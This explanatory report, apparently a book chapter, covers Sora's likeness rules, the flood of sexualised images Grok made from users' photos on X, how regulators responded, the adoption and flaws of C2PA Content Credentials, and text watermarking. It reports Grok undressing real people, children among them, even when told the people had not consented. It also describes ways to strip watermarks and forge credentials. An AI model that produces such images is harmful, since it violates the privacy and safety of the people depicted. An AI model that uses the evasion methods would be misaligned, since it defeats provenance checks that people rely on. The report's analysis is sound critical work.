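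Sora already had an opt-in rule for living people. At launch, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that the app would use a person's likeness only with their consent. Users could record themselves and choose who might put them in a video, and OpenAI restricted uploads of photos that showed real people. Private people therefore had stronger protection at launch than SpongeBob, a character owned by a large media company. That counts against the idea that developers protect only those who can sue or sell them a licence. OpenAI still had a commercial reason for the rule, because few people would record themselves for an app that let strangers use their likeness however they wanted.

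Despite the consent rule, the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his agreement. By 20 October OpenAI had strengthened its protections for voices and faces and promised to respond quickly to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). It had also responded to objections from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family about videos of him. OpenAI kept an opt-out rule for dead public figures, under which estates could ask it to stop depicting them, and cited "strong free speech interests" in such depictions. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law-review article, argues that this leaves families to search the internet for misuse that OpenAI could have prevented. Dead people with no estate to represent them have even less protection.

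OpenAI later relaxed one restriction. Its *Creating with Sora safely*, from March 2026, allowed users to upload photos of real people under certain safeguards, with stricter limits for anyone who looked young, but still blocked public figures who had not joined the consent system.

An opt-in rule lets a studio sell permission to use its work, and OpenAI agreed a partnership with Disney worth about $1 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the date other companies' software would lose access. OpenAI also ended the Disney partnership, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews. In August Disney agreed to let TikTok's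 users draw on hundreds of its films, according to Bi (2026) in China's National Business Daily. By October OpenAI was discussing transferring Sora to a start-up co-founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, which would turn it into a tool for film-makers, but the two sides had not settled terms.

### What Grok produced, and how much

Users can publicly ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and it posts the result. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that made such edits easier, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and arrange them in sexual poses. Musk helped publicise the trend. Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, reports that he had Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect".

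Three organisations measured what followed.

| Who measured | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a research group | 25 December to 1 January | Looked at images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of them women |
| *The New York Times* | Nine days | Analysed images Grok posted | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days | Classified a sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI, then scaled up to all 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children |

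Computer Weekly gives the AI Forensics figures, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* compares the counts by the *Times* and the Center. The *Times* counted only images of women, over a shorter period, which explains much of the difference between the two totals. AI Forensics found many such images in a period that began four days before the new feature, so the feature probably made an existing problem worse.

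The Center judged 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images (65 per cent) to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million of the full 4.6 million, or roughly 190 a minute. If the sample was random, chance could move this total by only about 1 per cent. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the people in the images had consented. The Center did not check, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so the 3 million include any images that users made from photos of themselves. Consent cannot excuse the images of children, one of which began as a selfie a child took before school. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated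 an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### The company's restrictions and the official response

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X introduces the photo-editing feature |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on edits that undress people |
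| 19 May | American platforms' duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours begins |
| July | A British MP asks the High Court to order safeguards in Grok; xAI sues to block a Minnesota law |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 2 December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" begins to apply |

Limiting the feature to paying users meant fewer people could use it, and payment details make an offender easier to trace. But subscribers could still make the same pictures, and X now earned money from everyone who did, much as Meta did from its surcharge on suspected scammers. The 11 days the Center studied ended just before the limit began, so its figures don't measure the limit's effect.

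X and xAI then went further, banning edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocking the feature in places where it was illegal. A geographical block still leaves a woman in a country with a strict law exposed to users in countries without one.

The restrictions did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still sexualised pictures of people when told they had not consented. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material that remained on xAI's platform.

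Some governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ofcom, the British regulator, has moved more slowly. On 15 January it welcomed X's new measures but continued its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it had still not issued a provisional finding by mid-October. It had found a separate fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age, which X fixed. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's access to concentrate on whether X protects people from illegal material. Its case concerns X as a social network rather than Grok as a product because, as Ofcom explained in February, Britain's Online Safety Act only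 partly covers AI chatbots.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse images on its platform as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely related to it, so X should have included it in the reports. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave its riskiest product out of its risk reports.

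The courts have not settled who is responsible. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the MP Jess Asato wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. In the United States, people have sued xAI over the images, and xAI has sued one of its users. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Prosecuting users may deter others, but it does not require xAI to change its filter.

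### Removing images and preventing them

Since May, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act has required sites and apps that host users' posts to give people a way to report intimate images published without consent, and to remove those images within 48 hours of a report. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, requires a victim to supply a signature, the image's location, a statement that they did not consent and contact details.

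The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. By the day after the duty began, the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can complain about a site that misses the deadline. These are signs of enforcement, but they don't show whether platforms now remove images faster.

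The law would also have been of limited use against Grok. Its rules for platforms took effect four months after the scandal, and it defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual activity, which excludes most pictures of people in bikinis. It applies only once an image is published and does not require generators to refuse to make one. At the rate the Center measured, Grok would have posted about 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one.

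The EU's new ban applies to the generator itself. It covers AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). It also covers systems whose makers put them on the market without reasonable safeguards against such use, which matters more for Grok because xAI sells it as a general chatbot. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, but national governments and the European Parliament added it after the scandal, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced its existing rules.

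Minnesota has also banned nudification technology, and xAI argues that the ban violates the constitutional right to free speech. Techdirt has no sympathy for Grok's pictures but thinks xAI is probably right, because the law is so broad. A court may strike down a carelessly written ban before it protects anyone.

### What explains the difference

Technical difficulty explains little of X's failure to limit undressing edits from the start. OpenAI restricted uploads of real people three months before X introduced its feature, and X found a way to limit undressing edits within days of the outcry. A filter that stops abuse but allows swimwear adverts is harder to build, which may account for some of Grok's later failures. Until a company can build one, it can refuse all undressing edits.

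Studios can enforce their rights sooner and more easily than the people in Grok's pictures can, even though child abuse images are a serious crime and courts are still deciding how copyright applies to AI. An American copyright owner can sue without waiting for a regulator and claim up to $150,000 for each work that somebody deliberately infringes. The people in Grok's pictures can sue too, but most are private individuals who would have to pay for a novel case, and many may not know that the pictures exist.

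Under the threshold rule, slow enforcement can greatly weaken a company's incentive to refuse edits. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Spread over 3 million images, £18 million comes to £6 each. Suppose X loses 10p in goodwill each time it refuses a legitimate edit. If X were certain to pay the £18 million, it would save money by refusing any edit with more than a 1.6 per cent chance of being abusive. If it put the chance of a fine at one in a hundred, the expected fine per abusive image would fall to 6p, and the threshold would rise to 62.5 per cent.

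Being organised helped the studios, because their trade body and agents could object within hours. But campaigners, regulators and several governments soon supported Grok's victims too, and X still chose a paywall as its first restriction.

ChatGPT's image generator is a useful comparison because OpenAI, like xAI, sells chatbot subscriptions to the public. OpenAI forbids intimate images of people who haven't consented. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, from September 2026, describes how a language model checks each request before it reaches the generator. A second model then checks the text, any uploaded photo and the finished picture. These rules suggest that competition for subscribers doesn't force every company to be as permissive as xAI. However, the document doesn't report how often the checks fail, and it appeared after the scandal had shown the consequences of weak ones. OpenAI may also have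 commercial reasons to be strict, since it wants to sell to businesses and work with film studios.

xAI made different choices. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to a *Washington Post* report that Vergnolle cites, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The company also advertised a "spicy mode" for its video generator. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. French prosecutors go further and suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. They have not proved it. If they are right, the pictures brought X a gain instead of a loss, and even a perfectly accurate filter would have cost the company money until a court or regulator made the pictures expensive.

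## Content Credentials and the labelling of AI-made media

Content Credentials are signed records, attached to a photo, video or sound file, that describe the file's origin and any edits. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Adobe attach them to pictures that their AI models make, and several camera makers attach them to real photographs. Credentials help people identify an AI-made picture after it exists, whereas a filter can stop a generator from making a harmful one. They work only if somebody shows people the information. In autumn 2025, five large platforms labelled only 169 of 516 AI-made test posts. Companies usually benefit from signing files, but a social network gains little from displaying the information.

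### How a credential works

An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the technical standard for Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes its aim as global, opt-in adoption, so nobody has to use the standard unless a law requires it.

A camera that supports the standard writes a *manifest* for each photo, a block of statements such as the camera's model and the time. C2PA requires every manifest to record whether the program created the file or opened an existing one for editing. For new content, the manifest must also give a source type, which separates a camera's picture from an AI model's. The camera then computes a hash of the picture and puts it in the manifest. Unlike PhotoDNA's hash, this one no longer matches after even a small change to the picture. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature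 with the matching public key, which comes with a certificate identifying the signer.

If the photographer then crops the picture in Photoshop, the program adds a second manifest, with a record of the crop and a hash of the new version, and signs it with Adobe's key. Software that checks the file recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It also checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted certificates. The hashes won't match if someone has since altered the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, and the signature check will fail if someone has altered the manifest.

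A valid signature on a Content Credential shows which key signed its statements and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. A photographer can point a signing camera at a screen displaying a fake, or attach a false caption to a real photo. A missing credential shows even less, because the picture could come from an AI model or from a ten-year-old camera.

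Someone can also make a real picture look fake. *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes feeding a real photo into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for an AI watermark. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns of such attacks and recommends linking credentials to an invisible watermark so that each can be used to check the other.

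### One photograph on its way to a social network

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood, a newspaper publishes it and a reader posts it on a social network. The picture's provenance record can be lost at any of these stages.

| Stage | How the record can disappear |
|---|---|
| Camera | The camera doesn't support the standard, or the photographer has switched the feature off |
| Editing | The program drops the manifest, or changes the picture without adding a new one |
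| Newsroom | An editor removes the camera's manifest to protect a source |
| Website | The publishing system makes smaller copies without signing them, or the delivery network strips the data |
| Reader | A screenshot creates a new file with no history |
| Social network | The upload software deletes the manifest, or reads it and shows nothing |
| Months later | The signer's certificate expires, and checking software rejects the file |

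If each of the first six stages preserved the record nine times in ten, only 53 per cent of photos would reach the viewer with it intact.

Some of these losses are deliberate. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations, advises publishers to delete all earlier manifests and add their own, because the older data may reveal where a photographer was standing (IPTC, 2026). LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, but the copy it displays no longer contains them, so a reader who saves the picture can't check the credentials independently. A watermark or fingerprint can sometimes lead back to a stored copy of the manifest, but IPTC notes that these methods also produce errors.

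IPTC has tried to count how many credentials reach the public. Its *C2PA content credentials* (2026) covers 6,845 images that IPTC's software fetched in runs between 19 May and 1 July 2026. Only 15 (0.22 per cent) had a manifest, and four of those came from IPTC's own website. Thirteen passed the checks, one had changed since signing and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None had a camera maker's signature, although a photo signed by Adobe may have come from a camera.

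The sites with credentials ranged from *The Kathmandu Post* to small outlets in Chad and Mauritania, so the count doesn't show how common credentials are on social networks or at the large picture agencies. Some of the images may also predate cameras that can sign them. But even if chance had halved the measured share, the true share among such sites would still be under half of one per cent.

### Who signs, and for what gain

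The people who most needed to prove their footage was real had little money to pay for the tools. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) describes how the human-rights group WITNESS and its partners began building tools for trustworthy photos and video about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They wanted an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera and pitched it to large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016. Gregory thinks they were too early.

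Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019. Photographers and illustrators pay for Adobe's software and want credit when their work circulates. According to the first version of the C2PA standard, creators had no secure way to attach their authorship to a file. Adobe could build one into programs it already sold. Microsoft, which had been working on a related project with the BBC, helped found C2PA in 2021.

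Camera makers began with expensive models. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Canon offers its version to news organisations in particular, which have a reason to pay for proof that a picture is genuine. A broadcaster that signs its reports can also show which clips on other websites are its own. France Télévisions signs its daily news for this kind of purpose. IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the expense comes from adapting the newsroom's systems.

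Even these buyers and sellers have waited for each other. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reports that camera makers were holding back until news publishers used the system, and publishers until more cameras supported it. A newspaper gains little from a camera that signs its photos if readers never see the signature.

Labelling is easier for AI companies, because the picture comes straight from their own software and adding a label costs them little. Labelling also helps them comply with new laws on marking AI content, and before those laws they could point to it when legislators were worried. Artists and publishers can use an extension of the standard to state that nobody may train AI on a file. The European Commission is assessing this extension as one of several machine-readable ways to opt out, with a final list due in late 2026. The statement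 travels with the file, but it protects the artist only if the AI developer reads it and has a reason to obey.

Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in 2025, add a credential only to photos edited with AI. PetaPixel calls this backward, because it is much easier to prove that a photo is real than to prove that one is fake. Under Samsung's rule, viewers can't tell whether a photo without a credential is untouched or was edited with AI and then lost its data. PetaPixel also blames Adobe's initiative for shifting its marketing towards AI labels when concern about AI became fashionable. Samsung's rule does help viewers identify AI-edited photos when the data survives, but it doesn't help a witness show that a photo is genuine.

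### Why so few posts have labels

IPTC tells platforms that credentials would let them label AI content automatically, win users' trust and save work for moderators. Most of these benefits require platforms to read the credentials, but only winning trust clearly requires showing them to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on authenticity, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform that does this gets much of the benefit, while the harm falls on users who mistake a fake for a real event.

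Labels can also annoy the people who supply a platform's content. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes creators who avoid AI and regard a mistaken badge as a "scarlet letter". Many of those mistakes come from software that guesses whether something looks AI-made. Labels based on credentials should be wrong less often, but users may not tell the two kinds of label apart.

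To test how platforms label AI-made media, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in autumn 2025. Just under a third got a label. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate for images, at 55 per cent. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said that labelling was still improving.

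In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI generators. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that hadn't improved. The samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. The test was also fairly easy, since the makers of these well-known generators say they mark their output, and someone planning to deceive people would choose a tool that doesn't mark it.

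IPTC examined the March results and found that generators and platforms were using different formats:

| Generator and its method of marking | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Content Credentials | Labelled all | Labelled all | Apparently didn't read them |
| Google: Content Credentials, in another version | Labelled all | Missed | Apparently didn't read them |
| Meta: an older kind of metadata tag | Missed | Labelled | Labelled some |

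LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67 per cent. If about a third of Instagram's 105 images came from Meta's generator, it missed more than half even of those.

These incompatibilities explain which pictures went without a label, but they explain less well why the problem lasted. IPTC proposes that each generator write both kinds of mark, which requires no new technology. Meta promised labels in February 2024 and sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet two years later its generator apparently added no Content Credentials and Instagram apparently didn't read them. LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, one of the standard's founders, recognised every credential in the test but missed Meta's simpler tag, so commitment to one standard doesn't guarantee complete coverage.

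Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement the standard immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". He has an interest in seeing the standard spread, but the platforms have not publicly named an obstacle that would prove him wrong. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, asked them to name their obstacles publicly so that others could help.

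Meta's treatment of adverts also suggests that motive matters. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, Meta has scanned ads on Facebook and Instagram for AI-made media since June 2026, including media made with other companies' tools, and automatically adds a disclosure. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee a month later (Gutelle, 2026). Both moves came shortly before or after new laws and rules on AI content, so they don't show what the companies would have done without them.

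### Signatures that fail

Displaying credentials more clearly would help only to the extent that the credentials are trustworthy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They conclude that people should not yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

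In an example from Golaszewski and colleagues, Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. C2PA had made the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy, because the permitted method involves asking an outside server about the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids it.

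They also found that an attacker could replace the timestamp that shows when somebody signed a file, because the signed data doesn't refer to it. They changed a photo's location on a Google Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, because the phone had left the location outside the protected part of the file so that people could remove it later. A picture from an Arizona government pilot scheme passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered it. American law requires officials to keep election records for longer than that (22 months).

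C2PA certifies products that follow its standard, but it relies mainly on what their makers report and doesn't examine the source code. The makers therefore don't need to find a lenient laboratory, as the vendors Anderson described did. A camera maker also loses little if a stranger believes a forged photo.

The standard's owners adopted some of the proposed changes in version 2.3, from January 2026, but none in version 2.4, from April. Some of the changes also appear in the Pixel 10 Pro. IPTC defends the system and says that recent versions have dealt with the early flaws, for example by requiring secure timestamps. The main objection remains, because a required timestamp is still unreliable if someone can replace it with another. C2PA acknowledges that its design detects tampering but can't stop anyone from deleting a manifest.

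### People who cannot safely be identified

A credential that proves where a photo came from can also help someone find the photographer. An illustrator who wants credit may welcome that, but a person filming police violence may not. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, note that C2PA's own study of possible harms lists loss of control over personal information and the suppression of speech.

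The standard doesn't require anyone to include a name, and it allows sensitive details to be removed, though IPTC says that many tools don't yet support removal well. C2PA has also weakened its promise to creators. An early version of its specification said that creators and publishers "always have control" over which data a file includes. In a later version, *Content Credentials*, software makers are only "strongly encouraged" to offer them control over certain data.

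IPTC's answer is that a source can prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs the picture in its own name. This is sensible for a photographer backed by a newspaper, but a witness whom no newsroom knows must either publish without a credential or risk being traced. If audiences come to distrust unsigned pictures, as IPTC hopes, that witness will be worse off than before the standard existed.

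Apple has used this weakness to argue for a rival system. Its Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the data at the camera's sensor, develops the photo on Apple's servers and adds Apple's signature. Apple (2026) says that systems based on C2PA add their data only after capture and can tie a picture to a particular device or person. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objections that people can still photograph a screen and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The feature also helps Apple sell phones, and it benefits only people who can afford one.

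### California's deadlines

California now requires both the marks and their display. The European Union has a marking duty of its own, but California's law goes further into what a social network must show. It takes effect in stages:

| Who must act | From | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of AI image, video and audio generators | 2 August 2026 | Embed a hidden mark naming the provider, the system and the time; offer a free tool that checks for it |
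| Platforms and search engines with over 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Detect provenance data, show whether AI or a camera made the content and let users inspect the details; don't knowingly strip the data |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | Don't knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the mark |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028 | Embed a record by default in content from new devices |

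The last two rows follow AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). At first the rules for AI providers covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September 2026 California removed that threshold with immediate effect. It also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label and allowed providers to rely on someone else's checking tool, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

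Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test conducted with WITNESS in August, soon after the duty began. Seven of 13 large providers appeared to have no public checking tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image its own generator had made. The legislature had passed the original law in 2024, though some companies may have needed a few more weeks to comply.

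Copyright owners influenced the rules for platforms before the rules took effect. The 2025 version allowed a platform to meet its duty by letting users download a post with its provenance data attached. Owners complained privately that this would encourage piracy, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Under the final text, published by CalMatters (2026), a platform that chooses this method must offer the data in a form that users can't easily attach to other content. Platforms can also display the data themselves or link to a site that does. The change makes little difference to viewers, and it shows how quickly an organised group can get a technical rule rewritten.

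The law does not require a platform to label an AI picture uploaded without a mark, so a platform can comply fully and still show many unlabelled fakes. But the law would cover the failures in Indicator's audits, where platforms ignored marks that were present.

The law's pressure on platforms will depend on how courts count violations. According to the text of the September amendments on CalMatters, the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a platform's failure to show labels counts as one violation a day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, or roughly $1 of every $110,000 in revenue for Meta. If each unlabelled post counts, the 90 images that Instagram missed in March would cost $450,000 a day.

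## Text watermarks before and after European law required them

A Content Credential is attached to a file, so it is lost when somebody copies a chatbot's answer into an email. A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying. Google has watermarked its chatbot's text since 2024. OpenAI had a working text watermark by then but didn't release it, partly because it feared losing users to rivals. In August 2026, a European law began requiring AI companies to mark the text their systems generate. Anthropic and OpenAI then introduced watermarks, but most people can't use either company's detector.

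### How word choices carry a signal

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would be likely.

In the simplest watermark, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to label half of the vocabulary "green" for each new word. It slightly raises the probability of the green words, then samples as usual. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can work out which words were green at each position and count how often the text used them.

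Someone who writes without the key picks green words about half the time. In 200 words, chance gives about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1. A text with 130 green words is therefore 30 / 7.1 = 4.2 standard deviations above chance, and about one unmarked text in 70,000 would score that high. Short texts give weak evidence even when the watermark works perfectly. A 50-word text with the same proportion of green words is only 2.1 standard deviations above chance, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score that high.

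Rewriting weakens the signal by more than the share of words changed. If the green half depends on the four preceding words, the detector can test a word properly only when that word and those four are unchanged. If an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of the words can still be tested properly. The 30 extra green words in the example fall to about seven, one standard deviation above chance. Translation or a complete rewrite removes the signal altogether.

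### How Google's method differs

A green list changes the model's probabilities, so it can make the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by changing only how the software randomly picks each word.

The software chooses each word through a knockout tournament between candidates drawn using the model's own probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for each possible word. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50 per cent chance and the software draws two candidates. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance rises to 75 per cent. If the scores are reversed, its chance falls to 25 per cent, and if they are equal, it stays at 50.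 The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so on average "overcast" still appears half the time.

The winning word in this example scores 1 in 62.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a word chosen without the key. The full method adds more rounds with new scores, and the detector combines the scores across the whole text.

The same arithmetic explains why factual text is hard to mark. If the model is 99 per cent sure of the next word, both candidates will nearly always be that word, whatever its score. The winner then scores 1 in only 50.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, after which the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Code and mathematics have many such places. The model also has few choices when asked to correct only punctuation, because the person has already chosen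 nearly all the words.

Google DeepMind tested the watermark on some of Gemini's answers and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. It found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The ratings were a good test of whether the watermark made Gemini worse, but they could not show whether users would mind if other people could detect that they had used Gemini.

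### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI asked its users about that. In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had debated a text watermark internally for about two years, and that one had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one insider said, according to the article's opening as reproduced by OODA Loop. The Decoder reported that insiders put the method's effectiveness at 99.9 per cent with enough text, but that figure means little without the false positive rate and the length of the text.

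Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quotes the article's account of two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69 per cent of ChatGPT users believed such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

People don't always do what they say in surveys, and those who would use a product less might not leave it. But a watermark costs almost nothing to run, so even a modest loss of customers could easily have been its largest cost. The wording of the question also matters, because each company might lose users by acting alone even if few would leave when every company had a watermark. Willison concluded that a watermark put its seller at a disadvantage and did little good, because a determined cheat could switch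 to another model.

OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had prioritized marking images and audio. The update, quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI*, described the text watermark as highly accurate and effective against local changes such as paraphrasing, but weaker when someone translated the text or had another model reword it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between words, then delete those characters from the text. The text before each word would then differ from what the model had when it chose that word, so the detector would look for the wrong pattern.

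OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. The concern has some basis, because a watermark depends on how many of the words the model chose. If a Polish researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole translation carries a mark. A native speaker who asks Claude to fix the commas in an equally original paper gets back text with almost no mark. Anyone who treated the mark as proof of cheating would therefore penalise the researcher for needing a translation.

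All these objections have some merit, but they also suited a company that wanted to keep its users. The *Journal* described staff as torn between a commitment to transparency and the wish to attract and retain customers. The available evidence doesn't show which reason was decisive. Google introduced its watermark during the same period, so competition did not make watermarking impossible.

### Where a watermark helps the seller

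*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains why incentives to adopt watermarks differ between markets. Its analysis covers pictures and sound as well as text.

| Market | Who gains from a watermark | Who may resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that buy AI for their own work | The buyer, which can see how much its staff use the service and what it is worth | Employees who fear surveillance, and sellers whose product turns out to be little used |
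| Social networks with their own AI generators | The network, which learns how people use its generator, and viewers who want to know what is real | Users who want to pass off AI work as their own |
| People who publish AI content elsewhere, such as students and authors | Teachers, readers and publishers | The AI company, which has little reason to produce evidence of its tool's involvement |

OpenAI's survey fits the third row well. The people who want to know whether an essay came from ChatGPT are mostly not its paying customers. This is the same kind of externality as Varian's unprotected computers, since a watermark would benefit a teacher at the seller's expense.

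The evidence for the first row is weaker. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, yet it introduced a text watermark only when European law required one. OpenAI leaves the watermark off for business customers unless they ask for it. One explanation is that a business can already see how much AI it uses from its bill and account records, so a watermark would only add a way to identify which documents the AI helped write. Susser and colleagues describe their cases as stylised and offer no sales data to test them.

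They propose that institutions use watermarks to measure how common AI content is, not to judge individual texts. They compare this to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread without identifying any patient. This can work even with a poor detector. Suppose a university knows that its detector catches 17 per cent of AI-written essays after typical editing and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If the detector flags 500 of 10,000 essays, about 2,500 must be AI-written, because 17 per cent of 2,500 is 425 and 1 per cent of the remaining 7,500 is 75.

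The university has a useful estimate without accusing anyone, and students have less reason to evade a test that can't get them into trouble. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the detector catches 17 per cent of AI-written essays. If students edited less than the university assumed and the detector caught 34 per cent, the same 500 flags would imply only about 1,200 AI-written essays. Any such measurement would need regular checks on how people edit AI text before they hand it in.

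Susser and colleagues also say that surveillance could become the main economic reason for watermarks. A video watermark can hold enough information to identify the account that made the video. Text offers too few free word choices to carry a strong mark identifying the user, and Anthropic says that its watermark contains no information about the user.

### What European law requires

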